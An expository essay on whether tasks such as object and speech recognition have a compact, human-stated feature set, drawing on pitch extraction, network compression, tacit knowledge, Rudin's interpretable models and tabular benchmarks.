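# Tasks without a compact human-specified feature set, and the limits of feature engineering for interpretable models

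## Features, interpretable models and what "compact" means

Machine learning is a way of making programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. A common use is classification, in which the program takes an input, such as a photograph, a recording or an email, and gives it a label, such as "car", "the word yes" or "spam". For some classification tasks, people can name a few properties of the input, and a short calculation on them is enough to choose the label. This proved much harder for other tasks, such as recognising an object in a photograph or a word in a sound wave. Engineers tried for decades to write down the properties a computer would need, but the programs that finally did these tasks well were neural networks, which work out their own properties from examples and store them as millions of numbers.

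That history leaves open whether such tasks have no short list of properties that a person could state, or have one that nobody has found. The answer matters for building models that are both accurate and readable, because a readable model needs inputs that people can understand.

A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model uses to make its prediction, such as the number of times "free" occurs in an email for a spam filter. A feature extractor is the procedure that computes a feature from the raw input, which is whatever the sensor or file delivers, such as pixel brightnesses, air pressure readings or strings of characters. Simple models often do badly when they get the raw input directly, as the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out, so they often need a feature extractor.

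A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each result leads either to another test or to a label. With only a handful of features, both are interpretable in the strict sense that a person can follow the whole computation from features to prediction.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples. In a network trained on photographs, the units nearest the pixels tend to respond to edges, later ones to corners and contours, and still later ones to parts of objects, though nobody specifies these features. A program of under a hundred lines can define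 a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing about them from the program.

Feature engineering is the work of choosing features and writing their extractors by hand, which produces hand-designed features. Feature learning fits the extractors to data, usually inside a neural network, and produces learned features. The difference is easy to miss when a person does the extracting. Logistic regression is a linear model that uses a fixed curve to turn its sum into a probability. It can use a few facts reported by a doctor, such as whether the uterus has a scar, to recommend whether a patient should have a caesarean delivery. Here the doctor extracts the features, and the model contains no description of how the doctor does it. Given the pixels of an MRI scan instead, the same model cannot make useful predictions,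 because no single pixel has any noticeable correlation with complications.

### The pitch of a voice

Some features have extractors that fit on an index card. The fundamental frequency of a sound, which listeners mostly hear as its pitch, is one divided by the period, and the period is the smallest positive time shift that leaves the sound wave unchanged. De Cheveigné and Kawahara (2002), in *YIN, a fundamental frequency estimator for speech and music*, turned this definition almost word for word into a program. Slide a copy of the recording along by τ samples, subtract it from the original, square the differences and add them up over a window of W samples:

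d(τ) = (x₁ − x₁₊τ)² + (x₂ − x₂₊τ)² + … + (x_W − x_W₊τ)²

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive samples of the recording. If the wave repeats perfectly, d(τ) is zero when τ equals the period. At 22,050 samples per second, a voice at 120 hertz repeats about every 184 samples, so the program should find a dip near τ = 184.

Real voices never repeat perfectly, so the deepest dip is always at τ = 0, where the copy has not moved, and a shift of two periods can match slightly better than a shift of one. De Cheveigné and Kawahara remove the dip at zero by dividing each d(τ) by its average over the shifts up to τ. To avoid choosing a shift of two periods, they take the smallest shift whose dip falls below a threshold of 0.1. With these changes and two further refinements, gross errors (estimates more than 20 percent off) fell to 0.5 percent on a small set of speech recordings, compared with 10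 percent for the plain autocorrelation method they started from. The audio software library librosa now provides a version of the procedure as a single function call.

Pitch alone is usually enough to tell whether a speaker is a man or a woman. Poon (2011), in *Contribution of voice fundamental frequency and formants*, recorded ten male and ten female students holding the same vowel. The men's voices lay between 118 and 159 hertz and the women's between 210 and 246, so a threshold of 185 hertz classifies all twenty correctly. This is an easy test because the sample is small and uses only one vowel. Two larger studies that Poon reviews, with about fifty and about ninety speakers, found that pitch alone was roughly 96 percent accurate. *A Survey on the Feasibility of Sound Classification on Wireless Sensor Nodes* cites 100 percent accuracy on clean, voiced speech and more than 93 percent under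 worse conditions. Busquet, Efthymiou and Hildebrand (2023), in *Voice analytics in the wild*, recorded thirty speakers on five devices at once and found that the devices gave significantly different measurements of the same voices, which made predictions of the speaker's sex less accurate.

These percentages are accuracies, meaning the share of cases that a model labels correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand but can be misleading. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99 percent accurate but never detects the disease. Many studies therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

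Suppose that three women have pitches of 170, 210 and 230 hertz and two men have pitches of 120 and 180 hertz. The woman's voice is higher in five of the six possible pairs of one woman and one man, so the AUC of pitch as a score for "woman" is 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating the AUC doesn't require a threshold, but calculating accuracy does. A threshold of 165 hertz classifies four of the five speakers correctly, while a threshold of 175 hertz classifies only three correctly.

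### The wheel of a car

"Has a wheel" would be a useful feature for a program that detects cars in photographs. A child can tell whether a photograph shows a wheel, but the program receives only pixels, and there is no obvious way to define a wheel in terms of pixels. A wheel is round, but its image is an ellipse when photographed from an angle. A shadow may fall across it, the sun may glare off the metal, and the fender or a pedestrian may hide half of it. Each complication needs another clause in the definition, and the clauses interact.

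A feature can be stated in code or in words. It is stated in code when someone can write an explicit procedure that computes it from the raw input, as de Cheveigné and Kawahara did for pitch. It is stated in words when language has a name for it and a person or a trained network measures it. "Has a wheel" is easy to state in words but very hard to state in code. The same is true of the uterine scar that the doctor reports.

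People forget that naming a variable does not connect it to the thing it names. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a small causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks transparent because the reader connects the word "rain" to actual rain. The mathematics does not depend on the names, so if "rain" and "sprinkler" were replaced with random strings, the model would compute exactly what it did before, but the reader would no longer know what it was about. One reply to the essay reasonably objects that size still matters, since a model with five unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to understand than one with five thousand.

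### Why counting features is not enough

A claim that object recognition needs thousands of features, or only five, has no content until somebody specifies what may count as a feature. Without such a restriction, one feature is enough for any classification task, because the definition of a feature allows it to be the correct label. For the car detector, this feature is "is a car", and the combining rule is "answer with the value of the feature". The resulting model makes no errors, and its rule is trivially readable.

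The trick works because the extractor does all the work and nobody counts it. The remedy is to count it. Suppose a model has extractors E₁ to E_k and a rule g that combines their outputs into a prediction. Write |E| for the length of the description of E, in some agreed programming language, with every stored number included. Then the compactness of a task at error tolerance ε is

C(ε) is the smallest value of |E₁| + … + |E_k| + |g| among all models whose error on new inputs is at most ε.

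A task is compact at that tolerance if C(ε) is small. (This definition is based on a formal theory of description length, and no algorithm can compute the quantity in general.) The label feature now counts like any other feature. Its rule is very short, but its extractor is a complete car detector, and the description has to include all of it.

The definition includes a tolerance because the features a task needs can depend on how much error is allowed. A pitch extractor and a threshold are enough to tell men's voices from women's with up to 5 percent error, but a lower error rate may take more. In one of the studies that Poon reviews, pitch alone was 96.2 percent accurate, while the first four formants (the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract) together identified every speaker correctly. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a task is compact merely because they have different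 error rates in mind.

A trained network is long by this measure. Ten million weights at two bytes each fill 20 megabytes, about as much text as thirty novels. The hundred-line program that defined the network can't replace the weights, because it produces the trained network only when combined with the training examples, which usually take up more space than the weights. But the network's length is only an upper limit on C(ε). A thirty-page description could still exist, even though decades of attempts to write one have failed.

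A model's description can be much shorter if the model may use a person's perception, or a trained network's, without counting it toward the length. "Has a wheel" is then only three words. A car detector might need only a few such phrases and a rule for combining them, so a task with no known short description in code could turn out to be compact in words. But the label problem returns, because anyone who can see wheels can also see cars, and "is a car" is three words too. The list of features must therefore exclude the label and its near-synonyms. Deciding which phrases are too close to the label takes judgement. "Has headlights" seems fair, but "looks like something people drive to work" seems too close.

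It also matters whether a person or a network measures the features. When a person measures a feature, other people can check it against the same photograph. A network can measure it on a million photographs overnight, but that network is as hard to interpret as any other, and its "has a wheel" output might respond partly to the road underneath. The rule that combines the features would still be easy to follow, so the model would count as interpretable from the features onwards, but the steps that produce the features would be hidden.

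### Four different claims

When someone says that a task "has no short list of features", they may mean any of the following:

1. No short list exists.
2. A short list exists, but nobody can state it.
3. A short list could be stated, but nobody has found it.
4. A short list exists, but its items mean nothing to people.

If no short list exists, C(ε) is large at the tolerance of interest, which is a property of the task and doesn't depend on the engineers' skill. Showing this would take a mathematical argument. A long run of failures by capable people is some evidence, but not very strong, because the same failures would occur if a short list existed but was hard to find.

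Pitch extraction is a reason to be cautious about that inference. By 2002 researchers had been proposing pitch extractors for decades, yet de Cheveigné and Kawahara reached error rates about three times lower than those of the best competing methods by adding a few steps of arithmetic that someone could have thought of earlier. But improving pitch measurement is a much smaller advance than building an extractor for wheels, and this example doesn't show that every difficult task can be solved with a six-step procedure.

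The claim that a short list of features exists but cannot be stated makes sense only for features that somebody perceives. If the list is short in code, anyone who has it can print it. But a person might respond to three cues in a face or a voice and be unable to name any of them. The list is then short relative to that person's perception, and the difficulty is putting it into words.

Meaningless items are the difficult case for interpretability. A hypothetical fifty-line program computes four numbers from a photograph and uses them to recognise cars, but none of the numbers corresponds to anything a person would ever notice. A reader could check the arithmetic and predict the output for any input, so the model is interpretable by the strict definition. Yet the reader would not know what the numbers meant, just like someone looking at the rain-and-sprinkler diagram with random strings for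 names.

These differences have practical consequences. If no short list exists, the builder must accept either more errors or a model that nobody can read. If a list exists but nobody has found it, the search is worth continuing. If people can perceive the features but cannot state them, it may be sensible to keep using people, or networks trained on their judgements, to measure the features. If the items on the list are meaningless, users can verify a short model, but it does not give them an explanation.

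Researchers disagree about which of these situations is typical, and they hold roughly three views. Some think that tasks such as recognising objects and speech depend on so many small regularities that no short list of features exists, and only a large learned model can hold them all. Others think that good features and a simple model usually suffice, and that when a task seems to need something complicated, it is often because nobody has worked hard enough on the features. A third group thinks that networks must learn the features before people can name them. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, another LessWrong essay, supports this view by arguing that a large network is hard to read because of the domain it has learned rather than the matrices that store it, so any other model of equal skill would also be hard to read at first.

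## The view that some tasks have no short list of features

The view that object recognition has no short list of features rests more on an argument about the world than on one about networks. The world is full of separate facts, many of which could easily have been different, and a program that deals with the world has to store a large share of them. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes this argument most directly. Lillicrap and Kording wrote it to persuade neuroscientists to study how brains learn before trying to describe what a trained brain contains.

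### From tic-tac-toe to balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. Lillicrap and Kording contrast this with Go. A Go player has to judge who is winning from a position, and nobody knows a compact way to do that. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, mostly without success.

Their explanation is that the usefulness of Go's rules is heavy-tailed. However many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still add up to a lot. Suppose each rule in an easy game is half as useful as the one before. The first three rules then provide 87.5 percent of the total benefit. Now suppose a harder game has a million rules, and the tenth is a tenth as useful as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as useful, and so on. The best ten rules then provide only about 20 percent of the total benefit,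 and the best thousand about half.

Lillicrap and Kording think that knowledge of objects is like this too. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and arguably a good deal about each, possibly megabytes. For example, they know that balloons are made of rubber or aluminium foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. People aren't born knowing these facts and couldn't work them out from first principles. A system that handles objects as well as people do needs a great many such facts, so a working model of it can't be short. Short models do exist where the world is simple. For example, scientists have good ones of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

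Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain the way physicists summarize a gas, using temperature and pressure instead of the positions of all its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of the animal's whole life.

### Why Go and balloons are different

Go and balloons are hard to summarise for different reasons, and the argument runs them together.

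A short program can play perfect Go. It needs the rules of the game and an instruction to play out every possible continuation and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. The program would never finish, because there are more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ possible games by Lillicrap and Kording's estimate. But the measure of compactness C(ε) depends only on a program's length, not its running time, so Go is compact by that measure. The strong Go networks that learned by playing against themselves are compact too. Their training examples came from the program's own games, so a few pages of code, run for long enough, would reproduce every weight. Go seems to lack a short procedure that is also fast.

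A large number of possible games does not show that a game lacks a short list of features. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and the number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps grow. Yet one line of binary arithmetic gives a winning move from any winning position.

A program of a few pages cannot print the facts about balloons. Those facts come from the world, so a system that uses them has to store them. This half of the argument could show that a task is incompressible if the task uses such facts, but it is not obvious that recognising a balloon does. Knowing a song about balloons does not help a system interpret pixels, and a clown in the image is only a weak hint that a balloon is there.

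The figure of 30,000 categories comes from a 1987 paper by the psychologist Irving Biederman, who argued there that people recognise objects from about three dozen simple shapes, such as cylinders and wedges, and the way these fit together. If Biederman was right, a very long list of objects needs only a short list of features, plus a line or two for each object. (Finding the shapes in an ordinary photograph turned out to be very hard, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

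The 30,000 categories also matter only for a system that has to recognize all of them. Most people who want an interpretable model want it for one narrow task, such as detecting whether a photograph shows a car. Lillicrap and Kording expect broad systems to be less compressible than narrow ones, so their argument is weakest for the narrow tasks where interpretable models are most in demand.

### How small the networks have become

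Lillicrap and Kording also wrote in 2019 that nobody could readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, to fewer than about 100,000 free parameters. They did not say how accurate a network of that size would be.

Results from the following year suggest that getting anywhere near it greatly reduced accuracy. ResNet-50 is a standard image network with about 25 million weights. It can be shrunk by pruning, which sets most of the weights to zero and keeps the rest. *Training Sparse Neural Networks using Compressed Sensing* (2020) describes a version with 1.7 million remaining weights, about a fifteenth of the original number, that labels 76 percent of the test photographs correctly, about as many as the full network. In *Soft Threshold Weight Reparameterization for Learnable Sparsity* (2020), a version with 230,000 weights labels only 50 percent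 correctly, against 77 percent for the full network.

But a short recipe might generate a million weights, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. In *PRANC*, Nooralinejad, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) tried this. They generated thousands of random networks from one seed, the starting number of a random-number generator, and built the final network by adding the random ones together in proportions learned in training. The seed and the proportions are enough to rebuild the network. They also point out that pruning saves less storage than it seems to, because you have to store the positions of the remaining weights as well as their values.

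*Kilobyte Models* (Dhayalkar, 2026) went further with a related method. Its smallest network for handwritten digits has 105,866 weights, all generated from 4,096 coefficients and a seed. At four bits each, the coefficients take up 2,048 bytes. The seed and a scaling factor bring the total to 2,060 bytes, about a page of text, not counting the code that rebuilds the weights.

| Task | Full network | Shortened version | Source |
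|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.99% | 98.60% from 2,060 bytes | Dhayalkar |
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 91.06% | 89.11% from 2,060 bytes | Dhayalkar |
| Small photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 88.92% | 81.48% from 10,000 coefficients | Nooralinejad and colleagues |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 77.01% | 50.35% from 230,000 weights | *Soft Threshold Weight Reparameterization for Learnable Sparsity* |

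The pattern fits Lillicrap and Kording's expectation that richer tasks need longer descriptions, though the methods differ between rows. Mixing random networks is also a crude way to search for a short description, and a better method could find shorter ones than any of these.

Dhayalkar also reports that a file of 4,116 bytes adapts ResNet-50 to tell 37 breeds of cats and dogs apart with 88 percent accuracy. But the file is useless without the pretrained network, which takes up roughly another 94 megabytes. Counting only the file hides most of the model's complexity, just as using "is a car" as a feature would hide the work of recognizing a car.

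The digit recogniser has a short description, but its coefficients mean nothing to people. Each one shifts nearly every weight in the network by a small, random-looking amount, so none corresponds to a loop or a stroke. A better compression method therefore wouldn't by itself produce a readable model.

Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may find something better than compressed weights, which they call an intermediate language. Their test for it is demanding, since someone who had it could code a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training it. They think it may also be impossible to understand such a network, and they suggest that people start looking for a proof. Their own argument is a reasoned conjecture, and they present it roughly as one.

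### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for work on programs that learn by trial and error, drew a similar conclusion from the history of the field. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they try to improve programs by building in what people know. This helps for a while, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that rely on search or learning overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

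Sutton's second lesson is more relevant here. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. He says people should build in only the methods that let a machine find and capture that complexity itself.

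The history doesn't establish this second lesson. Learning would have won even if short lists of good features existed for speech and vision, as long as finding them by hand took longer than waiting for computing to become cheap. Sutton also compares methods only by performance. Someone who needs a model that a doctor or a judge can check might accept some loss of accuracy to get one.

Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the celebrated learning systems still contain a great deal of human design, and that people have only moved the work elsewhere. They choose the network's architecture, assemble the training set and write the labels. In image recognition they build in convolution, which makes a network apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, because an object's position doesn't change what it is.

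Convolution is a good example because we can count how many weights it removes. Suppose a layer computes one new number for each pixel of a 28-by-28 picture. It needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights if every output has its own weight for every input, but only 25 if it slides one 5-by-5 filter across the picture. A person can state the reason in one sentence. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks use convolution "and certain kinds of invariances", but doesn't seem to notice that these are simple ideas about space and symmetry, the kind he says researchers should stop looking for.

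Brooks's argument helps someone looking for a short list of features less than his tone suggests. After people have contributed convolution and a sensible architecture, training still has to set millions of weights, and those weights determine what counts as a cat. Brooks restated the argument in 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, with speech recognition and language models as further examples. There he concedes that discarding explicit models of speech sounds, edges, shape, shading and colour constancy (seeing a surface as the same colour in different light) was critical to the success of learning. In the 2019 reply, he had called the lack of colour constancy a serious weakness of image networks and blamed it for a network mistaking a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. Both could be true, since hand-built colour models may have done more harm than good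 while networks without them still make mistakes that no person would.

The reply shows only that people have found some facts about images that can be stated briefly. Nobody knows how many more such facts there are.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Long before neural networks could recognise much, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi asked why skilled people can't explain what they do. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a thousand, or a million, but usually cannot say how.

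Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes what amounts to a test of a feature list. The British police kept a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips, chins and other parts of the face. A witness picked the closest matches, and the police assembled them into a likeness, which served only as one clue among others. A shortage of combinations was evidently not the problem, since 550 slides divided evenly among five parts of the face would allow about 16 billion faces, several times the number of people then alive. Polanyi adds that even a photograph may not be enough to recognise someone. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking.

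Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on details without attending to them. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on continuous small muscle movements, and a pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to keep playing. People do have this knowledge, but only as part of doing the whole task.

Some of Polanyi's own examples suggest that people can be unable to name the features they rely on even when the list is short. In one experiment, the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people several nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon reacted to those syllables before the shock arrived, but when asked, they could not identify them, even though the full list of features was only a handful of syllables that the experimenters had written down.

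The bicycle makes the same point with a formula. To correct a lean, as Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle of imbalance a:

r ∝ v²/a

Polanyi argues that memorizing the rule for balancing a bicycle keeps nobody upright. That is true of riders, but the rule would be very useful to an engineer programming a bicycle to balance itself. A skill that its owner cannot explain can still have a one-line description, which somebody else works out by measuring. Polanyi's 1962 paper accepts that people may find out how cyclists keep their balance.

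Tacit knowledge is therefore good evidence about how well interviews can reveal the features experts use, but weak evidence about C(ε). It helps to explain why engineers got lists of features that didn't work when they asked experts or drew on their own experience of seeing and hearing.

### Whether a description must be short to be understood

Lillicrap and Kording say that, at least so far, compactness is necessary for what they would call a meaningful understanding. Some people go further and equate compactness with understanding. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has defended a version of this idea.

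Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think it is nearly right to equate understanding with compression, but they treat compression as a consequence of understanding. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws by finding regularities in how the planets move. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them out in shorthand, but this would have relied on regularities in the notation and taught the stenographer nothing about planets. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. A person with such a model can predict facts about the subject instead of storing each one separately.

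They write the total cost of describing some data D with a model M as

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it. Kepler's laws make both terms small, which Queloz and Beckmann call elegant understanding. A large neural network makes the corrections small with an enormous model, and they call this opaque understanding. Their explanation for the human preference for short models is largely social. A person has to show others that they understand, and has to teach them, and conversation is a narrow channel. A chess grandmaster's feel for a position can count as understanding although the grandmaster can't put it into words, because the model is there and shows in the play.

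If they are right, people can understand a task without a short description of it, but need one to convey that understanding to someone else. An interpretable model is meant to convey understanding, so it largely still needs a short description.

A short list is also not enough by itself. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and all the other connectives using a single operation, A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B". This leaves only one symbol to learn, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and ordinary reasoning becomes very cumbersome. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy.

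A long description can still be readable. A field guide to birds runs to hundreds of pages, but a reader looking at one bird needs only one entry and can check it without the others. Lillicrap and Kording present facts about balloons as the sort of knowledge that nobody can compress, and they may be right, but each fact is a plain English phrase that any reader understands. A model could use a very long list of such facts and still be readable, provided that each prediction drew on only a few of them. Somebody would still have to find a way to measure the facts, and "consists of rubber" is as hard to define in pixels as "has a wheel".

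## The view that good features and a simple model usually suffice

Banks, courts and hospitals usually use models that take facts people have already measured and entered in a table, such as a borrower's missed payments or a patient's age, rather than raw pixels. For such data, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for years that a short, readable model is usually about as accurate as any other.

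Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models are always less accurate than black boxes. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin limits the claim to "structured data with meaningful features", where logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a deep network once somebody has prepared the data properly. Rudin treats images separately.

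Rudin came to this view while working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped much more than changing the algorithm, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, which the team could then correct. The most accurate models were small ones whose features were developed through this repeated reading and correction, so the argument is as much about feature engineering as about simple models.

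Rudin's best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of leaving jail. CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules, minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts and based on more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't prove that three rules are as good as the best machine learning. But Rudin cites other studies of reoffending that found little difference between algorithms.

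Mistakes are also more likely on long forms. Rudin calculates in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that a clerk who enters 137 factors, with a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong, has about a 75 percent chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁷).

### The FICO competition

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 loan applicants and held a competition to build a black box that predicted who would default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments, computes a small risk score for each group, and combines the scores in another small model. It was 73.8 percent accurate, with an AUC of 0.806. Among the black boxes, boosted trees (long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the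 earlier ones) had the best accuracy, 73 percent, and a two-layer neural network had the best AUC, 0.80.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller comparison. The ± figures show how much accuracy varied across ten test samples.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
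| 8-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Rudin's two-layer model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.4% ± 1.2 | 0.791 |

A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72 percent. The gaps between most of these models are smaller than the variation between samples, so it is fair to call them tied. That is enough for Rudin's argument, since the readable model then performs about as well as the others.

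FICO had already done the feature engineering. The table has 23 columns, such as the number of months since the last missed payment and the number of credit inquiries in the past six months. A programmer could write the extractor for each in a few lines, because it only counts entries or subtracts dates in a payment record. One column, "External Risk Estimate", appears from its name to be the output of another risk model. If the simple models depended on it, their complexity would be hidden in an extractor. Rudin and colleagues tested this by scrambling one column at a time. Scrambling the external estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18 percent but that of the two-layer model by only 1 percent.

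### Why a simple model might be there to find

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 for something that happens often in data analysis, which is that many quite different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this into an argument that simple, accurate models should be common. They define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

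all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is the amount of extra error that the user will accept. With θ = 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Several very different algorithms reach about the same error on the data. They have probably landed in different parts of a large Rashomon set, since such different searches would be unlikely to end up in the same tiny region.
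2. Every complicated model in the class has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives the same answer for nearly all inputs. For example, a shallow decision tree can often imitate a deeper one.
3. Imagine packing the Rashomon set with balls that don't overlap, each just wide enough to be sure of containing a simple model. If fifty balls fit, the set contains at least fifty simple models.

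The argument depends mostly on the second step. If "close" means disagreeing on at most 1 percent of inputs, that step guarantees a simple model whose error is at most one percentage point above that of the best complicated model, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. A large set mainly provides more simple models to choose from.

That step is plausible for a table of payment records, but for pixels it assumes the point in dispute. Many neural network designs recognise photographs about equally well, so photographs would pass the test in the first step, yet nobody has found a shallow tree over pixels that is nearly as accurate. A tie between algorithms is better evidence when one of them is already simple, as logistic regression was on the FICO data.

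Having many models to choose from is still useful. The TreeFARMS algorithm can list every small decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best one. On the COMPAS data, a user can browse the 1,365 best trees and pick one that fits what they know about the subject.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. An exhaustive search can sometimes provide that proof for a fixed table of data and a fixed class of models, such as trees with at most seven leaves. But no search covers features that nobody has thought of, so a company could never fully meet this requirement.

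### How noise favours simple models

Two loan applicants can have identical credit records, yet one repays the loan while the other loses their job and defaults. No model that uses only those records can get both right. Statisticians call this unpredictability noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that it is a large part of why simple models do so well on data about people.

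The argument starts with the variance of a model's errors. A model that is wrong on 10 percent of cases has an error variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If random noise flips each label with a probability of 20 percent, the error rate rises to 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19.

Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to the error on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the two, and its main term is

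√( (2σ²/n) × log(N/δ) )

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, n is the number of training examples, N is the number of good models, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. In the example above, this term grows by nearly half if N stays the same.

An analyst who tests models on data held back from training will notice the wider gap and switch to smaller models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real data sets and using a standard validation procedure to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen trees became shallower as the noise increased.

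The last part of the argument is that simple model classes contain a larger share of good models than complex ones do. Each extra level of a decision tree multiplies the number of possible trees, but most of the additions are useless or harmful, so the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers found this pattern in all 19 data sets they measured. With so many good models in the simple class, an even simpler one may be among them. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theorems.

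However, noise can hide complexity without removing it. Rudin and colleagues say that even if a complex process generated the data, the analyst has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise. But the penalty shrinks as data accumulate, because n is in the denominator. With a hundred times as many loans, the term above is about a tenth as large, and a bigger model might be worth using. The argument is therefore partly about how much an analyst can learn from a limited sample.

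It also gives little reason to expect a simple model for object recognition. Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. Recognizing a car in a photograph seems much closer to that case than predicting a loan default does, since people nearly always agree on the answer and chance plays little part. A simple model may still exist. Handwritten digits also have very little noise, and almost any method does well on them because the classes are far apart.

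### The competition in 2025 and 2026

The alternatives to simple models are stronger now than they were in 2018. One is the tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without further training. These models are as opaque as other neural networks.

Benchmarks compare such methods using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means the stronger method should win on about ten data sets for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings for 41 methods on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets.

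| Method | Elo, classification | Elo, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,377 | 1,383 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 793 |
| Random forest, default settings | 889 | 830 |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the linear model on about 78 percent of classification data sets and 90 percent of regression ones. The gap is wider in *TabArena* (2025), an earlier benchmark of 51 data sets. The linear model scores 919 there and LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, scores 1,532, so LightGBM should win about 97 percent of the time.

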